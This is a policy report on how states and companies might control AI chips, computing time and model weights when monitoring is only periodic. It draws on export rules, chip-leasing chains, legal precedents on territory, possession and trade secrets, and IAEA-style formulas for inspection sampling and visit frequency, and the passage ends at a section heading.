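# Control over AI computing power and model weights that cannot be watched at all times

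## What has to be controlled, and why nobody can watch it all the time

Governments and companies try to decide who may build and use advanced artificial intelligence by controlling the specialised chips it runs on, the data centres that house those chips and the trained models. The United States has restricted exports of the fastest chips to China since October 2022. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, choose their customers and can cut them off. Researchers have also sketched agreements under which states would check each other's data centres, somewhat as nuclear inspectors check reactors. In each case, those who claim control can see or hold the chips, data centres or models only part of the time.

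Control means the ability to decide who may use a thing and to stop others from using it. It is intermittent when it rests on checks or renewals at intervals, with no observation in between. An inspector might count the chips in a data centre in March and count them again in September; for June there are only seals, logs and the operator's word. (The operator is the party that runs the data centre and whose claims need checking. The inspector may be a state, an international body or a company.)

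### Chips, computing time and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Such chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. US export rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800, or about 1,975 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Since November 2026 the rules have also contained a threshold of 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, for the computing power that a data centre may supply to a Chinese company without a licence.

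Operators link chips into clusters that can work on one task, and a data centre may house one or more clusters. Clusters do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, the chips process a huge amount of data and gradually adjust a model's weights, the numbers it consists of, until the model performs well. In inference, the chips run the finished model each time someone asks it a question or sets it a task. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

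Chips are the easiest of these things to control because each chip is in only one place at a time. An inspector can count them, and if a smuggler takes one abroad, the data centre has one fewer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or trained models: large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and the number of operations is a measurable but rough proxy for what an AI system can do.

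Computing time is harder to control because a customer in one country can run a program on chips in another over a network, and no goods pass through customs. This is called remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls in the US Commerce Department, long advised that selling such a service fell outside its rules, since the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years can now need new authorisation because somebody else has started using them.

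The user of a data centre can change without anyone moving the chips. By May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from its rival xAI. The site has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. An inspector who only counted the chips before and after the handover would not detect the change of user.

Model weights are stored in files, and a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Copying them leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. The authorities can seize a diverted chip once they find it, but if they find one stolen copy of a model, they still don't know whether there are others. In January 2025 the US government put an export control on the weights of advanced models, as part of a wider rule on the spread of AI. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds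 Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in May 2025 not to enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

Other organizations hold many copies of developers' model weights by agreement. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own hardware for its cloud customers. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over that hardware.

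### Six meanings of "control"

When a company or a government says that it controls a cluster, it may mean that it owns the chips, possesses them, can observe what they do, can keep others from using them, can stop a use already under way, or can prove any of this to an outsider. People easily confuse these because the owner of most goods has all of them, but with rented computing power a party can have some without the others.

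*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, a Tom's Hardware article based on a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, describes a cluster planned for Malaysia. Aolani Cloud would own and operate about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the user would be ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which could not legally import the same chips into China. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer and faster than the H100. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025.

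| Meaning | What it allows | Who would have it in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Selling the chips or pledging them for a loan | Aolani, under a holding company in the Cayman Islands |
| Possessing | Reaching the chips, unplugging them, moving them | Aolani, as operator of the site |
| Observing | Seeing which chips are running and on what | Aolani for power, traffic and hours of use; ByteDance for the work itself |
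| Excluding others | Refusing a would-be user | Nvidia until delivery, Aolani afterwards |
| Stopping use | Ending a use that has begun | Aolani directly; the US government only by pressure on Aolani |
| Proving | Giving an outsider evidence that needs no trust | Probably nobody |

Knowing who owns a set of chips does not tell an outsider who uses them or who pays for them. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Aolani has stressed that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them. That is no doubt correct, but it leaves open who would be training models on them. It was also unclear who was paying for a cluster worth about $2.5 billion, when Aolani had some $100 million of hardware. Companies throughout the industry use chips they do not own. In *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public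 estimates of computing power, reports that cloud partners own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity.

Leases can also form a chain. At Narvik in northern Norway, the British company Nscale owns a data centre, Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 Nvidia chips in it from 2027, and OpenAI expects to get computing power in Norway through Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). Each company in such a chain can cut off the one it supplies, but Nscale may not be able to tell which of Microsoft's customers is using a given chip on a given day.

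Keeping an operator from getting chips takes different powers from stopping one that already has them. Nvidia vets its cloud partners before they receive any hardware, but after delivery it can no longer withhold the chips. Washington can't switch off chips in Malaysia either, but it can restrict Aolani's next order. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that under the November rule, operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. A cluster of 36,000 B200s would exceed the threshold at least 47 times over, even if each chip were no faster than an H100. The threat of restrictions should work on an operator that wants more American chips, but it is weaker against one that has all the chips it needs.

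Proof is the scarcest of the six. Nscale also rents more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that brought in 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* that Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing made no direct mention of ByteDance, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Outsiders had to work out from company papers who was using the cluster, which is one of the simplest facts to want to know about it.

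Attestation is a technical way for a chip to prove its identity or condition, for instance which software it has loaded. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a statement about itself. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature from a distance, but the signature can be trusted only if the secret key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting this key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since a thief who extracts the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere. An attestation also covers only the moment of signing, so the inspector needs other evidence for the hours until the next one.

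### Why the watching has gaps

The first obstacle to watching every chip all the time is the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. This unit measures speed, so one newer chip may count as several. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The chips sold but not yet running were therefore equivalent to about 4 to 8 million H100s, several times OpenAI's fleet, which Epoch AI puts at 1.7 million. The total was likely to double or triple in 2026.

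Even these totals are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the world's computing power as "Other" and does not estimate which country the chips are in. A companion database lists large data centres by location but covers less than half of the total, so an inspector who started from public information would not know where most of the chips were.

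The largest sites are easy to spot. Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, had the computing power of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and xAI's two Memphis sites together had about 550,000. Smaller sites are a harder problem because developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres share one training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of around 5,000 chips, each with about a hundredth of Project Rainier's computing power, could jointly carry out a run that an agreement forbids, so they would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret buildings. The US threshold is lower still, at 760 H100s, or about one part in 26,000 of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

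Ignoring small users makes the task more manageable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months. It says an inspector has to check that declared uses are what the operator says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Cameras that never switch off would help a good deal at known sites, but they would not help with sites the inspector doesn't know about.

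Many of the chips are also outside the exporting state's territory. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, without new technology, but only where the host lets them in. Licensing a sale does not in itself give the exporting state a right to inspect. Ansari observes that export controls presuppose the ability to verify who uses a chip after it is sold, detect its diversion through third countries and stop the same customer from renting equivalent power elsewhere, but provide none of these abilities themselves. Host states can see more if they choose to. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures would go to Malaysia, though, so another government would have to ask for them.

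Secrecy also limits monitoring. To be sure what a cluster is doing, an inspector would want to see the models, data and code, which companies keep from competitors and states keep from rivals. Military users have even more reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues therefore treat confidentiality as a requirement for any scheme. Inspectors could measure signals that reveal less, but these are also less informative. Power consumption shows that a large cluster is busy, but by itself it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Classifiers that combine power with network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work.

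Cost limits the options further. Baker and colleagues list the costs of making and installing sensors, setting up separate trusted clusters to re-run samples of the work, and in some cases replacing insecure chips. Building the monitoring into the chips would eventually avoid some of these costs. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Chips without the features will keep working for years after that.

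Even an inspector with unlimited staff and access could not track every copy of a model. A copy stored on a drive uses no electricity and occupies no chip, so none of the signals above would reveal it until someone ran it. Scher and Thiergart consider inference difficult to monitor because the inspector has to know about every copy in use. They see promise in securing a data centre so well that the weights cannot leave, and then monitoring it closely. This does not address copies that left before the security was in place.

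## How law recognises control that is not continuous

Courts have long decided who controls things that nobody watches all the time, such as remote islands, goods in another person's keeping and files on foreign servers. Their rules differ in what a claimant must show, how long it may go without exercising control, whose competing claims it must defeat and how it can lose control. Judges and lawmakers developed these rules without AI chips or model weights in mind, so applying them here means reasoning by analogy.

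In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare companies that sell "sovereign" AI to governments with the foreign oil companies that obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East through concessions in the twentieth century. A government could be sovereign over an oil field that a foreign company ran, and a government that hosts a data centre may be in a similar position. But settling who controls a given cluster requires a more exact test than this comparison provides.

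### Islands that officials seldom visited

The best-known test for sovereignty over territory comes from a dispute over Palmas, or Miangas, a small island between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia. The United States, which had taken over the Philippines from Spain in 1898, based its claim on Spain's discovery of the island. The Netherlands based its claim on contracts with local princes going back to 1677. The Swiss lawyer Max Huber, the sole arbitrator, decided for the Netherlands in *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), an award of the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

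The Dutch had done little on the island. When one of their officials landed in November 1895, the islanders told him no ship had ever called before, and he believed he was the first colonial official to visit. A year later the administration gave the island's headman a coat of arms. It also taxed the islanders, and its records list 88 taxpayers who owed one florin each.

Huber held that this was enough. He wrote that sovereignty is continuous in principle, but that no state can exercise it "at every moment on every point of a territory". He set no maximum gap. How much interruption is allowed depends on whether people live in the place, whether the claimant's undisputed territory surrounds it and how easily others can reach it. The Dutch had to show that they were acting as the sovereign by 1898, and that they had done so openly for long enough to give any rival "a reasonable possibility"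 of finding out. Spain had not protested in more than two centuries. Discovering the island gave Spain at most an incomplete title, which it never completed by governing there.

The award also addresses the possibility that the Dutch evidence was too weak to prove continuous sovereignty. The two governments had agreed that the island must belong to one of them, so Huber could not rule that neither had proved its case. He would instead have compared the two claims, and the Dutch claim, based on a few visits, some flags and a coat of arms, would still have prevailed over one based on a discovery that nobody had followed up.

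Three years later King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy accepted a much longer gap between acts of sovereignty. His award, *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1931), concerns Clipperton, an uninhabited atoll in the Pacific. On 17 November 1858 a French naval lieutenant declared the island French in a document he drew up on a merchant ship about half a mile offshore. A few of the crew managed to land, and the ship left three days later without leaving any sign of sovereignty. The French consulate in Honolulu had the declaration printed in a local newspaper. The next French act that the award describes came in November 1897, when a warship found three men on the island collecting guano for a San Francisco company. A Mexican gunboat arrived the following month and raised the Mexican flag.

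The king decided for France. He reasoned that a state normally takes possession of land by setting up an administration that can enforce its laws, but that an empty island has nobody to resist, so France had completed its possession when it arrived. He also held that France had not lost the island through 39 years of inactivity, because it had never intended to abandon it. Lorente Sariñena and Speckman (2023) recount that Mexican settlers later lived there and died after the Mexican authorities abandoned them during the Revolution. The award does not mention them. France has since become more careful, and its navy now makes regular "sovereignty missions" to the atoll, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

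In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice explained why a state can hold thinly populated territory while exercising little authority there. Norway had occupied part of eastern Greenland in July 1931, arguing that Danish sovereignty stopped at the edge of Denmark's colonies and that the rest of Greenland belonged to nobody. In its judgment, reproduced in the case-law database WorldCourts, the court required Denmark to show an intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of authority. Denmark could point to laws for the whole of Greenland, treaties in which other states let it exclude Greenland, and an 1863 concession that gave an Englishman the right to trade, hunt and mine on the east coast. The judges observed that earlier tribunals had often been "satisfied with very little" where the other side could not make out a better claim, above all in thinly populated country.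 No state except Denmark had claimed Greenland before 1931. Cavell, a historian at Canada's foreign ministry, describes the case as ground-breaking because the accepted view had been that a state needed settlements and extensive administration to acquire new land.

A state that has title to territory does not easily lose it. After the medieval Norse settlements in Greenland died out, the kings of Norway and Denmark had no contact with the island for about two centuries, yet in *Eastern Greenland* (1933) the Permanent Court of International Justice found no definite renunciation. In *Pedra Branca* (2008), a case between Malaysia and Singapore, the International Court of Justice held that a state can lose territory by failing to react when another state acts as the sovereign, although the facts must show the transfer clearly and without any doubt.

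These rulings are about title, which is the legal right to decide who uses a place. Between 1858 and 1897, France had no one on Clipperton who could have stopped a stranger from landing. A claimant can therefore win such a case without having had practical control, so Clipperton is weak support for a government's claim that it controls a cluster.

The rulings are still useful for judging evidence. If two states both claimed authority over a data centre, the host's licences, taxes and inspections would be the kind of acts that Huber accepted as evidence, and a modest number might be enough if the other state had only a clause in a sales contract. Secret arrangements would count for less. Huber thought that no state could govern an inhabited territory in secret for long, but a company can rent a cluster for years without outsiders noticing. For example, the stock-market filings of ByteDance's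 landlord in Norway did not mention the tenancy directly.

International judges generally disregard acts that a state performs after a dispute has begun, unless they continue an earlier practice, because the state may be acting to improve its case. An inspector could similarly disregard logs that an operator starts keeping only after a complaint. A burst of activity is also weaker evidence of control than a steady record. In 1998, a tribunal deciding a dispute between Eritrea and Yemen over a group of Red Sea islands had evidence of many arrests of fishing boats, but it hesitated to call them a continuous display of authority because they took place over so short a period.

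France could return to Clipperton after 39 years and find the island still there, but an operator can move chips by lorry, and a gap of several months is long enough for a large training run. Computing time is more like the guano. Whatever the three men had dug up before the French ship arrived was no longer on the island. The king had no reason to ask how much they had taken, because he was deciding only who had title, but someone checking an AI agreement would want to know how much computing time had been used.

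The Palmas comparison fits model weights even less well. Only one state can have exclusive authority over the island, but if two companies each hold a copy of a model, both copies would still work after a ruling on which company has the better title.

### Control that an army can restore

In the island cases, each government wanted the arbitrator to find that it was in charge. Governments accused of occupying foreign territory usually want the opposite, because an occupier has duties towards the people who live there. Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 treats territory as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and only as far as that authority "has been established and can be exercised". In *Contemporary challenges to IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict), the International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as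 effective control of territory by a state that has no title to it and no consent to be there. Ferraro (2012) calls the definition in Article 42 "somewhat vague", and judges have disagreed over whether an army must be exercising authority or need only be able to.

In 1948, a tribunal at Nuremberg trying German generals ruled that parts of Greece and Yugoslavia had remained occupied even though partisans held them at various times during the war, because German forces could have taken physical control of any part whenever they wished. The International Court of Justice was more demanding in 2005, in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda. It looked for proof that Ugandan forces had replaced the Congolese government's authority with their own. In its 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories, the same court said that an occupier need not keep troops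 on the ground if it can make its presence felt within a reasonable time.

Whether territory remains occupied while the army is away depends on how fast the army could return and make people obey. Here too, there is no fixed limit on the length of the gap. The occupier must have displaced the local government's authority in practice, and the occupation ends when the occupier can no longer enforce its own authority. The occupier does not need to show a better title to the territory than the local government, because occupation does not give it title.

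Response time is a helpful measure of control over a cluster. Malaysian police could probably reach a data centre in Malaysia within hours, while withholding future chips, as the United States threatens to do, may take months to hurt the operator. Whether a response comes within a reasonable time depends on what a violator can do before it arrives. Removing tens of thousands of chips takes days at least, so the police might well arrive in time. Sending a one-terabyte file of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, and an inspector who retakes the building after that is too late to prevent the transfer.

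The analogy also fails because control over a data centre can be hard to see. The inhabitants of an occupied town can tell who gives the orders, but a data centre's operator may keep the doors locked and the staff at work while a distant customer, or an intruder on the network, decides what the chips do.

### Possession through somebody else

Under US criminal law, people can possess a thing that is not in their hands. They have constructive possession of it if they have the power and the intention to control it, directly or through someone else. Being near it is not enough. The Supreme Court applied this idea in *Henderson v. United States* (2015). Tony Henderson had handed his guns to the authorities when he was charged with a drug offence, and after his conviction he could no longer legally possess any. He asked that the guns go to a friend who had agreed to buy them. The court held that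 such a transfer is allowed only if the new owner will not give the felon access to the guns or follow his instructions about them. Otherwise the felon would still possess them through the new owner.

The length of time a person leaves an object alone does not by itself determine whether he possesses it. The tenant of a storage unit still possesses its contents after a year without a visit if he keeps the key and intends to decide what happens to them. The prosecution does not have to show that he has more control than anyone else, since several people can possess an object jointly. His possession ends when he can no longer control the contents or no longer intends to.

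*Henderson* suggests asking whose instructions the operator of a rented cluster follows. ByteDance would not possess the chips in Malaysia just because it ran programs on them. If it could also tell Aolani Cloud, the operator, to move the chips or turn other customers away, a court might treat Aolani's ownership as a formality. An outsider would need the contract, and probably the companies' messages to each other, to establish whether ByteDance had that power.

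A developer that stores encrypted weights with a cloud company and keeps the only key is in a position like the tenant's. Constructive possession applies to a particular object, and every copy of the weights is a separate object. If somebody else has a working copy, the doctrine doesn't cover it, because the developer has no power over that copy and no way to reach it.

US law on digital evidence treats control of data as separate from where the data are stored. In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Ireland. An appeals court ruled that the warrant did not cover them. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether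 the data are in the United States or abroad.

The Act does not define control. The US rules on evidence in civil lawsuits also use the phrase "possession, custody, or control", and judges have read "control" there in two ways. Some require a legal right to obtain the documents on demand, while others accept a practical ability to get them without one. For example, a US company's foreign subsidiary might run a cluster and keep the usage logs. If the parent has no contractual right to the logs but the subsidiary's staff send them whenever it asks, the parent has control on the broader reading but may not on the narrower one.

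On either reading, the provider has control if it can obtain the data when the order arrives, even if it has ignored the files for years. A foreign claim to the same data does not remove that control, although in some cases the provider can ask a court to cancel or change the order because obeying it would break another country's law. The provider loses control when it can no longer obtain the data, for example because it has returned the only copy to the customer.

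This test suits weights better than the territorial cases do because it covers things that exist in many copies. Microsoft possesses its copies of OpenAI's models, whatever the two companies have agreed about ownership. But meeting the test shows only that a provider can obtain information. After a copy is handed over, the original can still be used, and an order to produce records gives investigators no control over which programs the cluster runs next. The Act also applies only when there is a valid legal order, usually in a criminal investigation, so it cannot replace a right of inspection.

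### Secrets and reasonable effort

Trade-secret law fits model weights most naturally, because it protects information that is valuable as long as others do not have it. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires whoever lawfully controls the information to take "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. EU Directive 2016/943 uses the same wording. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires the owner to take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. All three also require that the information have value because it is not generally known.

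Two American cases show that judges will tolerate imperfect security. In 1969 photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas and took pictures of equipment that the unfinished roof left exposed. The appeals court let DuPont sue and did not expect it to pay for a temporary cover over the site just to guard against spying from the air. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, had kept its drawings in a vault but had also let outside suppliers keep thousands of copies. A lower court threw out the claim, but the appeals court revived it because better security costs money and slows down work, and a jury could find that Rockwell had struck a sensible balance.

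Judges assess the owner's precautions against the value of the trade secret and the dangers the owner could foresee. A gap in protection is therefore acceptable if closing it would have cost too much for the risk it removed. The owner doesn't have to guard the secret better than a rival guards its own, or well enough to stop every thief.

Control of a secret can end much faster than title to territory. France kept its title to Clipperton Island despite neglecting it for 39 years. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a federal court in Virginia concluded that Church of Scientology documents were no longer secret after a critic had put them on the internet for about ten days. The person who first posts a secret may have to pay damages, but people who download it afterwards may be free to use it.

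A developer can probably meet this standard for its weights with the access limits, encryption and staff agreements that other careful companies use, and it can share copies with a cloud partner under a duty of confidence. For a cluster, the standard protects information such as the cluster's design and the customers' code, but not the chips, which are ordinary property.

Legal protection of weights does not ensure that they stay in one place. An owner who takes every reasonable step may still lose a copy to a foreign intelligence service that no court can reach. The law also allows others to discover the same information independently or to work it out from a lawfully obtained product. It is less settled whether a company may reproduce a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions, and the answer may depend on the terms of use the company accepted. For an agreement between states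 that limits who may have a dangerous model, "reasonable measures" would be too weak a standard if it took into account only the developer's commercial loss.

### Objects that nobody can reach

The most generous rule applies to satellites. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 provides that a state that registers an object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it in outer space. Going into orbit does not change who owns the object. If it comes down in another country, that country must return it to the state of registry.

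The state only has to show that the object is the one on its registry. It keeps its rights even if it can no longer steer the object or receive a signal from it, however long the silence lasts. A rival that reached a dead satellite first could not claim it as abandoned merely because nobody had contacted it for decades. "Control" in Article VIII is therefore a legal authority that a state can keep after losing every practical means of using it.

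Of all these rules, Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty most resembles the United States' claim over exported chips, since in both cases a state's authority follows an object out of its territory. A list of serial numbers could serve the same purpose as the space registry, identifying each chip even after years without an inspection. But no state may claim sovereignty over outer space, so a satellite in orbit is not also subject to a territorial government. A chip in Malaysia is under Malaysian law, and Malaysia has not agreed to send back every chip that is in breach of an American licence. Article VIII would directly cover an AI chip aboard a satellite.

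Registration would help much less with weights, because a list of model copies contains only those that somebody has declared.

### Reasonable effort, or a better claim than any rival's

These rules contain two standards for how much control is enough. The first is reasonable effort in the circumstances. Trade-secret law applies it explicitly, and Huber's award comes close by making the permissible gap in control depend on how remote the place is. The second is better control than any rival's, which decided the Greenland case and would have decided Palmas if the Dutch evidence had been weaker. Constructive possession and the CLOUD Act depend on what a party is able to do, and Article VIII depends on a registration, so they help establish the facts but do not set the amount of control required.

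A standard of reasonable effort suits a party with a duty to look after something. A data-centre operator could meet it by counting its chips every month, vetting its customers and reporting losses promptly. The standard's weakness is that what counts as reasonable depends on which circumstances are considered. Measures that make sense for a company protecting its profits may be far too light for a state worried about weapons, so an agreement using this standard has to name the danger against which effort is judged. Even then, the operator may do everything required and still fail to stop a diversion.

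Comparing a claimant with its rivals suits disputes in which somebody has to win. The test is easy to apply to a cluster, because the chips are in one place and either the host state or somebody else can cut off their power. But a claimant can win with very poor control if nobody else has done more, as the Clipperton award shows. Huber had to choose between two governments because they had agreed that he must. An inspector does not have to choose, and can conclude that no one has shown control of a cluster even if one party has better evidence than the rest.

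Comparing competing claims to control of model weights loses most of its meaning once a second copy exists outside the owner's reach. The developer may have better title, locks and records, but the holder of the other copy can still run the model.

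## How often to inspect and how many chips to check

To judge an operator's claim, an inspector needs a more exact standard than "reasonable effort" or "a better case than any rival's". Under a statistical standard, inspections give sufficient control if they would find a violation of size S within time T of its start, with probability P and a stated rate of false alarms. For example, an agreement might require a 95 per cent chance of finding within 90 days that 1,000 chips are missing, with false alarms in no more than one inspection in a hundred.

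All four numbers matter because almost any scheme will eventually find a large enough violation, and an inspector who reported a violation at every visit would never miss one but would also accuse honest operators. The time limit also has to leave time to respond, because finding a violation does not stop it. P is the chance of finding a violation if there is one. The chance that an operator is honest when inspectors find nothing also depends on how likely a violation was before the inspection.

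### How nuclear inspectors choose the numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, already uses such numbers. Its equivalent of S is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

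The time limit depends on how fast a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested the plants it would need. In an essay on whether safeguards can keep up with the growth of nuclear power, Roberts writes that the agency's timeliness goals are to detect the loss of a significant quantity within the minimum time needed to make a bomb.

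The agency commonly sets P at 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high. It generally sets the probability of a false alarm at about 1 per cent.

A state can take a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once or a little at a time. Small thefts are hard to detect at plants that handle the material in bulk, for example as powder, because they can be smaller than the measurement error. Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers, so an operator that removes ten a week will be 520 short after a year. Computing time is more like the powder, because an operator could misuse a few per cent of the hours and blame idle chips or faulty meters.

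Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras for continuity of knowledge, meaning evidence that nothing relevant changed while the inspectors were away. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Some seals are single-use and carry a number and unique markings. Others have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of cable and records every opening. Inspectors have to examine the container as well as the seal, since a thief might cut through the back of the container. If a seal is broken, inspectors measure the contents again, because the break alone does not prove a theft.

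Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips once, seal the racks and afterwards check mainly the seals. They would have to recount the chips in any rack that technicians opened to replace faulty ones. Unlike uranium in a sealed drum, however, a chip in a sealed rack can still be used, even to run a forbidden program for a customer on another continent. To find out how the operator used the chips, inspectors would need other evidence, such as logs or samples of the work that they could rerun.

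### The size of the sample

Suppose an operator declares N chips and D of them are missing. The inspector picks n serial numbers at random from the operator's list and looks for those chips. Any one missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The inspector overlooks the violation only if all D missing chips escape, which has a probability close to (1 − n/N)^D. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

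P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^D

Rearranging this gives the number of checks needed for a chosen probability:

n ≈ N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/D)]

The IAEA uses the second formula, rounded up, to decide how many items to check. If an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and the inspector would have to check about 2,950 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

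| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 26% | 690 | 2,280 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | 6,700 | 20,570 | 25,890 |

The number of checks needed therefore depends largely on S and the size of the declared fleet. If 1,000 chips are missing out of a million, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

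A violator gains nothing by spreading thefts over several sites if inspectors check all of them. Suppose ten sites each declare 100,000 chips, and 100 are missing from each. With 300 random checks per site, an inspector has only a 26 per cent chance of finding a missing chip at any one site, but a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one across all ten. If the inspector visits only one site and makes 300 checks there, the chance stays at 26 per cent. This is a reason to set S for a whole country or company, and to plan the checks at its sites together.

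The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises a gap, but an operator could fill the empty places with broken or cheaper chips. The IAEA lists dummy items among the usual ways of hiding a diversion. If an inspector recognises only half of the dummies, the chance that 300 checks find at least one of 1,000 missing chips falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Scher and Thiergart propose matching each chip to a unique identifier and checking it for tampering, which would make dummies harder to pass off. The calculation also holds only if the inspector, rather than the operator, chooses which racks to open.

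### The timing of visits

An inspector who counts every chip correctly still learns only what was there on the day of the visit. Suppose inspectors come at random, λ times a year on average, and a violation lasts t years. If we divide that period into m short intervals, each has a chance of λt/m of containing a visit, regardless of when the last one was. The chance that no interval contains a visit is (1 − λt/m)^m, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one visit during the violation is therefore 1 − e^(−λt).

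If inspectors visit four times a year on average, the chance that a visit falls during a 30-day violation is 28 per cent. With twelve visits a year, the chance is 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 36 visits a year.

If the operator knows the inspection dates, the chance of detecting a violation can be zero. When inspectors come on the first day of every quarter, an operator can remove chips on 5 January and return them in early February, well before the April inspection. However, with fixed quarterly dates, inspectors are certain to visit during any violation that lasts longer than a quarter, whereas four random visits a year would miss a 92-day violation about 36 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to combine fixed and random dates.

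An inspector who visits during a violation may still miss it. If each visit has a probability p of exposing the violation, the overall chance of detection is 1 − e^(−λpt). Twelve random visits a year with 300 checks each would catch a 30-day removal of 1,000 chips 61 per cent of the time, and a removal of 100 chips only 23 per cent. To detect a 1,000-chip removal within 30 days with 95 per cent probability, the inspector would need about 38 such visits a year.

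The value of t depends on how long the evidence lasts, which may be longer than the violation. The IAEA accounts for this persistence time when it calculates the chance that a visit will detect an event. If the operator has to break a seal to remove the chips, the broken seal is still there after the chips come back, so even a visit on a date known in advance should reveal it. However, the inspectors might still arrive two months after a training run has ended.

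An operator with several sites could borrow chips from one to fill gaps at another during an inspection. To counter this kind of borrowing, the IAEA inspects linked facilities at the same time or within a short period. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead make random visits at short notice, relying on operating data that the plant sends to an electronic mailbox almost in real time. The operator has therefore already committed to its account of operations before it learns of a visit. A data centre could report its chip inventory in the same way.

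### When an operator would rather comply

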